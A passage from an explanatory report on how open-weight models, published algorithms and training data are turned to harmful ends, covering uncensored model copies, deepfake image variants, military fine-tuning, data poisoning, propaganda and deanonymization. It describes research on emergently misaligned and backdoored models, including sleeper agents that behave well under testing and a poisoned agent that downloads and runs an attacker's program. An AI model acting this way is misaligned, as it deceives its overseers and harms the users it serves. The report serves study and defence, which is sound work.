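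The copies make the models hard to remove. Only 24 per cent of the makers also distribute copies, and if Hugging Face removes an original, the copies remain in other accounts and on other sites. Copying is much more concentrated than making, with three accounts producing 52 per cent of the copies. One of these accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, but more than 7,000 copies from other accounts remain.

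Makers also published more original uncensored models, rising from about 89 a month to about 338 after a new tool automated most of the work in late 2025. Chinese models were the basis for 1 per cent of uncensored repositories in early 2024 and have been the basis for roughly half since mid-2025. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the general popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models.

10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 programs that used or recommended these models. It classed 411 of them, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest were ambiguous. Many were general chatbots, and people have lawful reasons to want a model that refuses less, such as writing violent fiction or testing the security of their own network. The 25 per cent is a share of public programs,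 so it leaves out criminals who keep their code private, and it doesn't measure how many people use the malicious programs or how much damage they do.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The two studies searched in different ways, so comparing their totals does not show whether the number has risen or fallen. The uncensored models in the earlier study averaged 15,461 downloads each, though a few very popular ones account for much of this. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5 per cent of the uncensored models as not for all audiences, and the flag does not stop anyone from downloading a model.

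### Image models built to depict real people

Fine-tuning can also give a model a skill that its developer never intended. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied variants of image models that people had trained to produce pictures of a particular person. A typical variant is a small file of extra weights, which a user adds to an unchanged image model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. Making one can take as few as 20 pictures of the person and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

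Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute collected every model variant labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times. The label was misleading in some cases, as one of the women depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. The variants came from 2,804 users. About half had uploaded only one, while one user had uploaded 975.

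In a second part of the study, the researchers hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. They found 2,083 made to depict identifiable people, and 96 per cent of these depicted women. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned the person's consent. For ethical reasons they did not generate any images, so they judged each variant's purpose from its name, tags and description. This method probably undercounts the variants meant for sexual images, because both sites had rules against such content and uploaders had reason to be discreet. The download figures also do not show how many images people made, since one variant can produce any number.

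At the time, Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its pages but allowed model variants that could produce such images if their sample pictures were acceptable. In May 2025, it banned variants depicting real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had saved about 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face. The ban made the variants harder to find but could not remove them from the computers of people who had already downloaded them.

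### Meta's Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known military case is ChatBIT, which Chinese researchers built from an early Llama model, as Reuters reported on 1 November 2024. Their June 2024 paper had six authors from three institutions, two of which were under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's People's Liberation Army. They fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and intended it to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions.

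According to Reuters, the researchers found that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured performance. A Meta researcher told Reuters that 100,000 records was a tiny amount of training data. The paper shows that people working for the Chinese military wanted to build on Llama and were able to, but not that the army ever used ChatBIT in operations.

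Meta replied that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and broke its rules against military use. It also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing heavily in its own AI. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced an exception to its rules that let US government agencies and contractors use Llama for defence and national security. The rules had no practical effect on the People's Liberation Army, which already had the files.

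Later evidence suggests that the Chinese military needs American models less than it did. In October 2025, Reuters found about a dozen procurement notices from that year in which units of the People's Liberation Army mentioned DeepSeek. The notices show what the units wanted to buy, not what was delivered or how well it worked. Still, they fit Meta's argument that Llama was replaceable.

In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) warn that the open release of highly capable models could affect how countries compete over military AI. The Llama case is weak support for this, because the model was small and old even then. A model nearly as capable as the best closed models would be a better test of the claim.

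### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning a model can change its behaviour in ways the person doing it did not intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about people, politics or ethics. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for or what it thought about humans and AI.

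On eight selected questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to a user who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment because the training was not meant to cause it.

A model trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did a model trained on the same flawed code when the user said the code was for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the change. The most likely explanation is that the model learned something general from examples of an assistant quietly harming the person it was helping.

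Training on insecure code also differed from removing refusals, because the resulting models still turned down many harmful requests, whereas a model without refusals mostly does what its user wants. A criminal who wants a reliable tool would prefer a model without refusals, since an emergently misaligned one could also give the criminal bad advice.

The researchers later published the work in *Nature* in January 2026, reporting rates of up to 50 per cent in some models. They found the effect in an open-weight Qwen model and in GPT-4o, which they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service without holding its weights. OpenAI could have monitored that training or withdrawn the altered model. With Qwen, both are left to the person doing the fine-tuning, who may test the model only on the narrow task and miss the other changes in its behaviour.

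### Hidden triggers

In another version of the experiment, Betley and colleagues trained the model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave the hostile answers to unrelated questions almost only when the phrase was present. Anyone who tested the model without knowing the phrase would have thought it was normal.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. An outsider can try to create one by poisoning someone else's training data, but a person who holds the weights can train it in directly. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sleeper Agents* to test whether ordinary safety training would remove the backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the request gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024.

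The researchers then applied standard safety training to the models, including training on examples of good behaviour and rewarding good answers. The backdoor survived and was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers also searched for requests that produced bad behaviour and trained the models not to respond badly to them. This taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well during the tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

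The study shows that good test results are weak evidence that a downloaded model has no backdoor. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the study does not show that anyone has hidden one in a popular open-weight model. People who use a variant from a stranger are most at risk, and the sharing of compressed copies would help a backdoor spread. Those who make the copies may not know who made the original model, and automated programs do much of the conversion. Compression is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, so a backdoor in a popular original could well survive in its copies. Deleting the original would not remove the copies people are already running.

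## How are published algorithms turned to harmful ends?

Researchers usually describe their algorithms in a paper, often with code. Anyone with suitable data and enough computing power can follow the description to train a new model, without an account with an AI company or a copy of an existing model's weights. The new weights belong to whoever trained them and have no safeguards unless that person adds some.

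Few people could afford to rebuild a leading language model even if they knew every step, but a specialised model that sorts images or proposes molecules may need only one server. Published methods are therefore most useful to people who want a tool for a single job.

### Reversing an objective

An algorithm's objective is a rule that scores each possible result, and the software searches for results with better scores. A route planner, for example, might subtract a point for every minute of driving, so that the quickest route wins. If someone changes the rule to add a point for every minute, the same planner will find the slowest route, using the same map and search method. An objective is often only a few lines of code, so it is easy to replace. A developer could reward a language model for changing people's minds, whether or not its claims are true.

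The best-known demonstration comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina. It had built a program that proposes new molecules and uses models to predict how they would act in the body. In 2021, a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak at a conference about how such technology could be misused. The staff had never considered this, and decided to test how their own program could be misused. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors published the result in 2022. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins later looked back on the experiment and its publication.

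The program normally rewards potency, meaning how strongly a molecule acts on its target in the body, and penalises toxicity. The team made it reward both. Two imaginary molecules with invented scores show the effect:

| Molecule | Potency | Toxicity | Potency minus toxicity | Potency plus toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 9 | −3 | 15 |

With the minus sign, the program ranks A, which would make the better medicine, above B. Changing the sign to a plus reverses the ranking, although the toxicity model still gives A a 1 and B a 9. A program can keep poisons out of medicines only if it can identify them, so a more accurate toxicity model is also better for finding poisons.

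The real program proposes molecules, scores them and shifts its next proposals towards whatever scored well. In under six hours on the company's own server, it produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, which surprised the team because the training data had not included them. Many others were new, and the program predicted that some would be more toxic than any publicly known chemical weapon.

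These were all predictions, as the team made none of the molecules, and a model's estimates become less reliable for molecules unlike those it was trained on. The known weapons among the results are the best evidence that the search had reached the right area of chemistry, but the team had steered the program towards molecules of that kind.

Most of the work also remains after a molecule has been designed. Someone still has to find a series of reactions that produces it, obtain the ingredients, some of which governments control, and carry out the reactions without being poisoned. In *A different shade of grey*, a reply to the paper, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough chemical weapons. This is a strong objection, because anyone able to make a new agent could probably make an old one, which is already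 known to work.

Planning the reactions has become easier since then. By 2023, researchers had connected language models to software that plans chemical syntheses and to laboratory robots that carry them out, and had used these systems to make ordinary products such as an insect repellent. The systems replace some of the expertise a user would need, but they do not supply controlled ingredients or a safe place to work, so making a toxic molecule remains much harder than designing one.

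### When nobody has to change the objective

Some algorithms can serve a harmful purpose exactly as published. Software that detects people in video has the same objective whether it is used in a driverless car to brake for pedestrians or in a police camera to follow people. Nothing in the method shows which use its inventors intended. Some developers, however, choose openly discriminatory objectives, such as recognising a person's ethnicity.

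In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues tried to measure how often research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, ends up in surveillance technology. *Nature* published a later version in 2025. The researchers collected more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and the more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

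Six of the researchers first read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents closely. They judged that 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents described extracting data about people. Most of these dealt with human bodies or body parts such as faces, and only 1 per cent of each group dealt solely with something other than people. Authors often used the word "object" for people as well as things. One paper on classifying objects never mentioned humans in its text, but small print in a figure listed "person" and "person sitting" among its classes.

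The researchers then searched all the patents for words they took as signs of surveillance. Among papers cited by a patent, the share cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from 50 per cent in the 1990s to 79 per cent in the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents increased more than fivefold. Trinity College Dublin, where one of the researchers works, names Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the institutions that contributed most.

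The word list is the weakest part of the study. It includes "surveillance" and "facial recognition", but also "street", "office", "hand", "purchase" and "recommend", and a single match anywhere in a patent is enough to count it as surveillance. A plain search for "hand" also picks up the phrase "on the other hand". The researchers tested each word by reading ten patents that contained it, and dropped unreliable words such as "store". Even so, a long patent for a warehouse robot could easily count as surveillance. Patent applicants also tend to list every use they can think of, so a mention of security cameras does not mean anyone built one.

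Most of the fivefold increase arose because patents cited about three and a half times as many papers from the 2010s as from the 1990s. The rest came from the growing share of surveillance patents.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used a narrower definition and got a very different result. It counted papers from 2015 to 2019 on tasks such as recognising faces, counting crowds and identifying the same person on different cameras, and found that these papers made up between 5 and 8 per cent of computer-vision research. The most common tasks were general ones that could improve many kinds of product.

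The two results are compatible because CSET classified papers by their task, while Kalluri and colleagues looked at how other people later used them. CSET would not count a paper on recognising objects, but that paper could still contribute to a surveillance patent. Together, the studies suggest that few computer-vision researchers work on surveillance directly and that many more produce methods surveillance companies can use, though the word list makes it uncertain how many more.

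### Re-ranking a political feed

Social media companies also rank posts by an objective, usually the predicted chance that a user will like, share or answer each one. Outside researchers have rarely been able to change that objective without a company's permission. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found a way to do it on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version published in *Science*, November 2025).

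In the summer of 2024, before the US presidential election, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension. Whenever they opened their feed, the extension sent it to a server, where a language model searched it for political posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, such as posts supporting political violence. The extension then rearranged the feed before the user saw it.

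For one group, the extension moved hostile posts far down the page, and participants saw 91 per cent fewer of them than their control group. For another group, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, and participants saw 23 per cent more. After a week, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control groups, ratings were 2.11 degrees warmer among those who saw fewer hostile posts (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06) and 2.48 degrees colder among those who saw more (0.17 to 4.79). Both estimates are uncertain, and the lower ends of their intervals are close to zero.

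Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each shift equals about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party, though each is small on a 100-point scale. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it cannot show how long the effect lasted, and the study did not measure votes.

The same language model served both groups, which is the most important detail for misuse. As with toxicity in the drug program, a tool that recognises hostile posts well enough to hide them can also promote them. Users might not notice the change, since about 74 per cent of participants said the extension had made no difference to their experience. The researchers also found no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts, so a company that monitored only those figures would probably miss the change too.

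Whoever controls a platform's objective can also apply it to every user and for longer than a week. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which nearly 5,000 American users spent seven weeks with either X's own algorithm or a chronological feed. People who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party identification did not change.

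Switching the algorithm off had little effect. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, explains that the algorithm had led users to follow new political accounts, which they kept following afterwards. This may help explain an apparently conflicting result from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 election, researchers moved users who had already spent years with the ranked feed to a chronological one and found no measurable change in several political attitudes over three months.

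Experiments on individual users also miss some effects of a ranking objective. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available for everyone to read. Switching a few thousand readers to another feed would leave the posters' incentives in place.

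None of these experiments shows that a platform's owner set out to change anyone's opinion. An algorithm's objective can have political effects that nobody intended. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, describes research suggesting that X shows people posts they disagree with because they reply to argue, and the algorithm counts those replies as interest. If that is the cause, the problem is a badly chosen objective rather than misuse, though an outsider who saw only the feed would have trouble telling which it was.

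### Whether to publish

Export controls cannot recall an algorithm that a journal has already published, so any restriction has to come before publication. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, argued in 2025 that universities do not take enough care before that point. The journalist Mark Say reports in *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research* that the institute fears espionage, theft and research partners who conceal their purpose, as well as the repurposing of published work. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the states that concern the institute are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

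ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* explains that attackers could steal tools built to counter misuse and study them to find new ways to avoid detection. For example, a program that detects fake images scores how likely each image is to be fake. A forger who has the program can keep altering an image until its score is low enough to pass. The Russian hackers who rebuilt their malware until antivirus software missed it used much the same method.

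One of the institute's 13 recommendations, according to DIGIT's *UK's AI Research Ecosystem Needs Heightened Security, Report Finds*, is that journals and other publishers adopt a standard pre-publication risk assessment. At present the incentives mostly favour publishing. *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025), from Cardiff University, where some of the report's co-authors are based, says that researchers have little reason to follow the government's existing security guidance.

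The first argument for openness is that readers can check published methods. Because Kalluri and colleagues published their word list, any reader can see that it contains "hand" and discount the results accordingly. In the drug-discovery paper, Ekins and colleagues withheld important details of their method from readers, though reviewers saw them. That was a reasonable precaution, but it means most chemists have to take the 40,000 molecules on trust.

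Defenders also need published methods. The University of Washington (2026) reports that the team behind the X experiment released its code so that others could test ways of making feeds less hostile. The researchers also released their data and analysis under the title *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Somebody could use the code to make feeds more hostile, as the experiment also did, but it affects only people who install the extension, and a platform's owner can change the ranking without the code. In this case, publication probably helps researchers who want to hold platforms to account more than it helps anyone who wants to manipulate users.

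The drug-discovery paper is harder to judge. The Swiss laboratory approved it before submission, the authors removed details, and the editor and reviewers then cut more. But the central idea, rewarding toxicity instead of penalising it, can be stated in one sentence, and the company had built its program on methods similar to freely available software, so the cuts would have slowed a competent chemist who could program only a little. Publication did, however, alert the White House, the FBI and the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons to the risk, and all of them contacted the company or invited it to speak. Ekins still asks whether the paper should have been published, and worries that governments could use restrictions on AI to attack science more broadly.

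A risk assessment would be most useful for a finding that is new, hard to rediscover and possible to misuse with few resources. It would be much less useful in computer vision. Judging by the sample that Kalluri and colleagues read, reviewers who flagged every method that could extract data about people would flag about nine papers in ten, with no obvious way to choose among them. Journal review also comes too late to protect work that a spy has already copied from a university's computers. Ekins recommends weighing benefits against risks before the research starts, when a team can still decide not to build the tool.

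## How does data open the way to misuse?

A published algorithm is of little use without data. Developers of language models get much of their data from the public web, where anyone can post and where people leave traces of their private lives. Malicious actors can therefore plant material for a model to learn from, or draw personal information from data that other people have left behind.

### Buying a way into a dataset

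Most early research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could get anything into a large dataset. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some website owners let their domain registrations lapse, and whoever buys the domain can put a different picture at the old address.

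The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets of captioned images. That is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M. In earlier experiments, an even smaller share had been enough to plant some kinds of error in a model.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers often train on a periodic copy of the whole encyclopaedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if someone makes a bad edit just before the copy is made, it stays in the copy after volunteers remove it from the site.

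Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, and six adopted a check that compares each downloaded file with a digital fingerprint of the original. The check catches files that change after a dataset's maker lists them, but misses any that were harmful from the start.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to express the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing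 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

With 100 documents the backdoor failed, but with 250 it worked at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which are the words and word fragments a model reads, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens:

| Model size (parameters) | Tokens in training data | Poisoned share | Roughly one token in |
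|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 620,000 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it from poisoning, possibly because larger models learn from fewer examples. If the pattern continues, poisoning will get easier as models grow, because developers will collect text from more places while an attacker will still need only a few hundred documents.

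Nobody has shown that this pattern continues in much larger models. A model with 13 billion parameters is much smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, which the team chose partly because it could measure the effect without further training. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the backdoor made a model switch from English to German, or made it answer harmful requests after poisoned fine-tuning. But the researchers placed the poisoned documents directly in the training data, so they did not have to get past a developer's filters. They also did not test whether a backdoor from early training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a safe assistant.

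### Does later training remove the poison?

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous behaviour survived later training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. When the trigger appeared, a successfully poisoned agent issued a command to download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

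The researchers tried each test request 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once, so the success rate for a single try is lower. The largest model succeeded on 92.7 per cent of requests when the trigger was ordinary text that might already be on the victim's computer. It succeeded on 10.5 per cent with an artificial trigger, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, succeeded on only 13.1 per cent of requests even with the ordinary text.

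These results required far more poisoned data than the gibberish did. The main experiments poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token dataset, or about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times the amount in the 250-document study. The attack still sometimes worked on the largest model at the lowest rate Hu and colleagues tried, which came to about 500,000 tokens. A few hundred documents might therefore be enough to make an agent behave dangerously some of the time, but probably not reliably.

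Two other studies found that clean training removed much or all of the poison's effect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, gave models a bias instead of a backdoor, for example by adding comments that praised Citroën over Renault. After clean training in following instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a clean round of training switched off a backdoor planted in the previous round.

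The difference between a bias and a backdoor may explain part of the disagreement. A bias shows up in ordinary answers, where later training can correct it, while a backdoor may stay dormant because clean training data never contains the trigger. But the backdoor in the third study did disappear, so how long the effects of poisoned data last probably also depends on when the data enters training and what it trains the model to do.

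### From a web page to a training set

Graf and colleagues also estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random web page would reach a model. They posted nothing on real sites, and instead replaced comments in saved copies of pages. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments. The software that turns pages into plain text kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters that developers use to discard poor text:

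0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. Spammers can work on that scale with automated tools. But the estimate leaves out sites' own spam defences and covers only one set of filters, so the real number could be much higher.

Some people already deliberately feed bad data to AI companies to protest the collection of their work. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the output of three tools used for this, including Nepenthes, which traps the programs that collect web pages in an endless maze of generated text, and Poison Fountain, which gives them text and code with deliberate mistakes. The study found that Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for language models, contained 564 documents from sites running these tools. One Nepenthes page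 had also reached FineWeb, a ready-made training dataset.

A single page of nonsense is harmless, but filters that let such material through are a more serious problem. Two-thirds of Poison Fountain's code samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet a public filtering system accepted 93.6 per cent of them, compared with 95.0 per cent of real code. Such filters check whether a document looks like good code or prose, but cannot detect whether it is correct. Many people would see Poison Fountain as self-defence, as they would the artists' tool Nightshade.

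### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of political poisoning involves Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, wrote that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and aimed them at AI models rather than human readers. According to Daly, a reporter at the Ukrainian site UNITED24 Media, NewsGuard put 15 of the network's false claims to ten chatbots, phrasing each in three ways. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of their answers.

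*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, found far less. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to each of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited a Pravda site to support a false claim.

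All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions, such as those about details of supposed biological laboratories that only Pravda sites had covered. Questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The authors conclude that the cause is a data void, a subject on which reliable outlets have published so little that a chatbot searching the web finds only poor sources. They also criticise NewsGuard for not releasing all its questions, for using questions designed to get past safeguards, and for counting some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation.

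The reply is better documented, but it is small and in English only, and neither set of questions resembles what people normally ask. Its main inference is also open to doubt. The authors argue that successful manipulation would show up across all kinds of question, but a propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to write about obscure subjects, where nobody competes. Data voids and manipulation could therefore both contribute, and the authors accept that someone can create a void deliberately. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that almost a fifth of chatbot answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, but could not establish whether large-scale manipulation was the reason.

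Both sides mostly measured what chatbots find when they search the web, which is poisoning at run time rather than in training. But Pravda material can also enter training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network's sites in Wikipedia articles and in the notes X users attach to misleading posts. The developers of the multilingual model described in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) now remove Pravda sites from their data before training.

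### State media and the language of the question

There is better evidence that governments shape models less covertly through training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that open training datasets contained text the Chinese state had scripted or selected for its media. When they trained a model further on such text, its answers about China's institutions and leaders became more favourable. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers to questions in Chinese than to the same questions in English.

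Models tended to describe governments more favorably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation, but the study's training experiment makes it more plausible that state media are a cause. Such influence need not involve misuse of AI, since state media write mainly for people and developers collect their output along with other text. But as Waight and colleagues warn, the chance to influence models gives governments another reason to control the press.

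The research group Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about the war in Ukraine, including whether Russia's massacre of civilians in Bucha was staged, and also found that the likelihood of disinformation in the answers depended partly on the language of the question (Euronews, 2026). *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared open-weight models that developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. When the questions were in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to which propaganda it will repeat.

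### Getting training data back out

If a passage appears often enough in a language model's training data, the model may predict it word for word, so someone who types the beginning can get the rest, including any address or phone number. Recovering text this way is called training-data extraction. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and some contained people's names and contact details.

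Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that an attacker can extract data from a model's answers alone, without access to its weights. A related technique tests whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained only on the patients of an addiction clinic, for example, a positive result can reveal that someone was a patient there.

Extracting training data from a model is a poor way to look up a particular person. The model may have memorised nothing about them, and it can invent a convincing phone number as easily as it repeats a real one. The danger is probably greater when a hospital or police force has fine-tuned a model on confidential files, because outsiders have no easier way to get those files.

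The law can also restrict data without restricting the models trained on it. A 2024 US executive order restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to "countries of concern", partly because those countries could use it to develop AI. Khlaaf and colleagues note that the order did not cover models trained on such data, although an attacker may be able to extract some of the data from them.

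### Inferring what nobody wrote down

A model can also infer personal facts that no one has on file. Suppose a woman complains on a forum that her tram was late again, that her students have stopped reading and that her knees are getting worse. She has not given her city, job or age, but after a few dozen such posts, a reader who knows which cities have trams could make a fair guess at all three. Language models can make similar guesses from ordinary text.

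Removing the woman's details from the training data would not help, because the model relies on general knowledge and on the posts that someone gives it to read. This misuse is also hard for safeguards to detect, because a request to summarise what a writer is like looks harmless. The model's guesses can be wrong, and someone who acts on them may harm a person who does not fit the description.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

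Once a model has built a profile of an anonymous writer, the next step is to find the person who fits it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can do this. For ethical reasons, the researchers mostly used people who had already revealed their identities. In one test, they took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web search to name each person.

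The agent had 338 people to find. It named 251 and got 226 right. Its precision, the share of the names it gave that were correct, was 90 per cent. Its recall, the share of all 338 people that it named correctly, was 67 per cent. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, whereas a human investigator might need hours.

An investigator who accepts only the surest matches gets higher precision and lower recall. A larger test shows the trade-off. The researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. One model summarised what each account revealed, a search picked out the 100 most similar accounts, and further models chose the best candidate and rated their confidence in the match. For every 1,000 people, the results work out as follows:

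| Precision | Recall | Correct matches | Wrong matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54.2% | 542 | 60 |
| 99% | 45.1% | 451 | 5 |

An older method that compared lists of attributes, such as employers and cities, had a recall of only 0.1 per cent at either level. At 90 per cent precision, the newer method's recall fell only from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent with 89,000, and the researchers project about 45 per cent with a million.

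These recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who links to a LinkedIn page may never have cared about anonymity and so may write more freely. Everyone in the larger test also had an account to find. Any match for a person with no account on the site would be wrong, so searching for such people lowers precision.

Other tests were harder. When the researchers split each Reddit user's posts about films into two profiles and tried to match them, recall at 99 per cent precision was only 2.8 per cent. Recall depended heavily on how much people had written. At 90 per cent precision, it rose from 3.1 per cent for users who mentioned one film in both profiles to 48.1 per cent for those who mentioned ten or more.

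Only one test involved people whose names had been deliberately hidden. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research, and appears to have named nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers had to check these matches by hand and are not certain of them.

Even the weaker results would be useful to the invented agency that hunts its critics abroad. It does not need to find everyone, and it may tolerate one wrong name in ten, despite the harm to the people wrongly named. Lermen and colleagues argue that a skilled investigator could always have used the same clues. The cost of that work protected most anonymous writers, but it has fallen to a few dollars per person.

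### How harmless records add up

Aggregation means joining separate records to learn more than any of them reveals alone, and it worked long before language models. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that postal code, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans.

The share is so high because few people in a postal code share both a birth date and a gender. Eighty years contain 29,200 possible birth dates, and two genders double that to 58,400 combinations. If a postal code has 10,000 residents, spread evenly over those combinations, about 84 per cent of them have a combination no other resident has. Anyone with a hospital file that omits names but lists postal code, birth date and gender can therefore identify most patients by matching it to a second file, such as an electoral roll, that lists the same facts next to names.

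Other kinds of record can identify people in the same way. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of people in a set of mobile phone records. Other researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings to named accounts on the film site IMDb. Both methods needed tables with comparable entries. A language model can compare a table with a diary, or a CV with ten years of forum posts, so far more records can now be linked.

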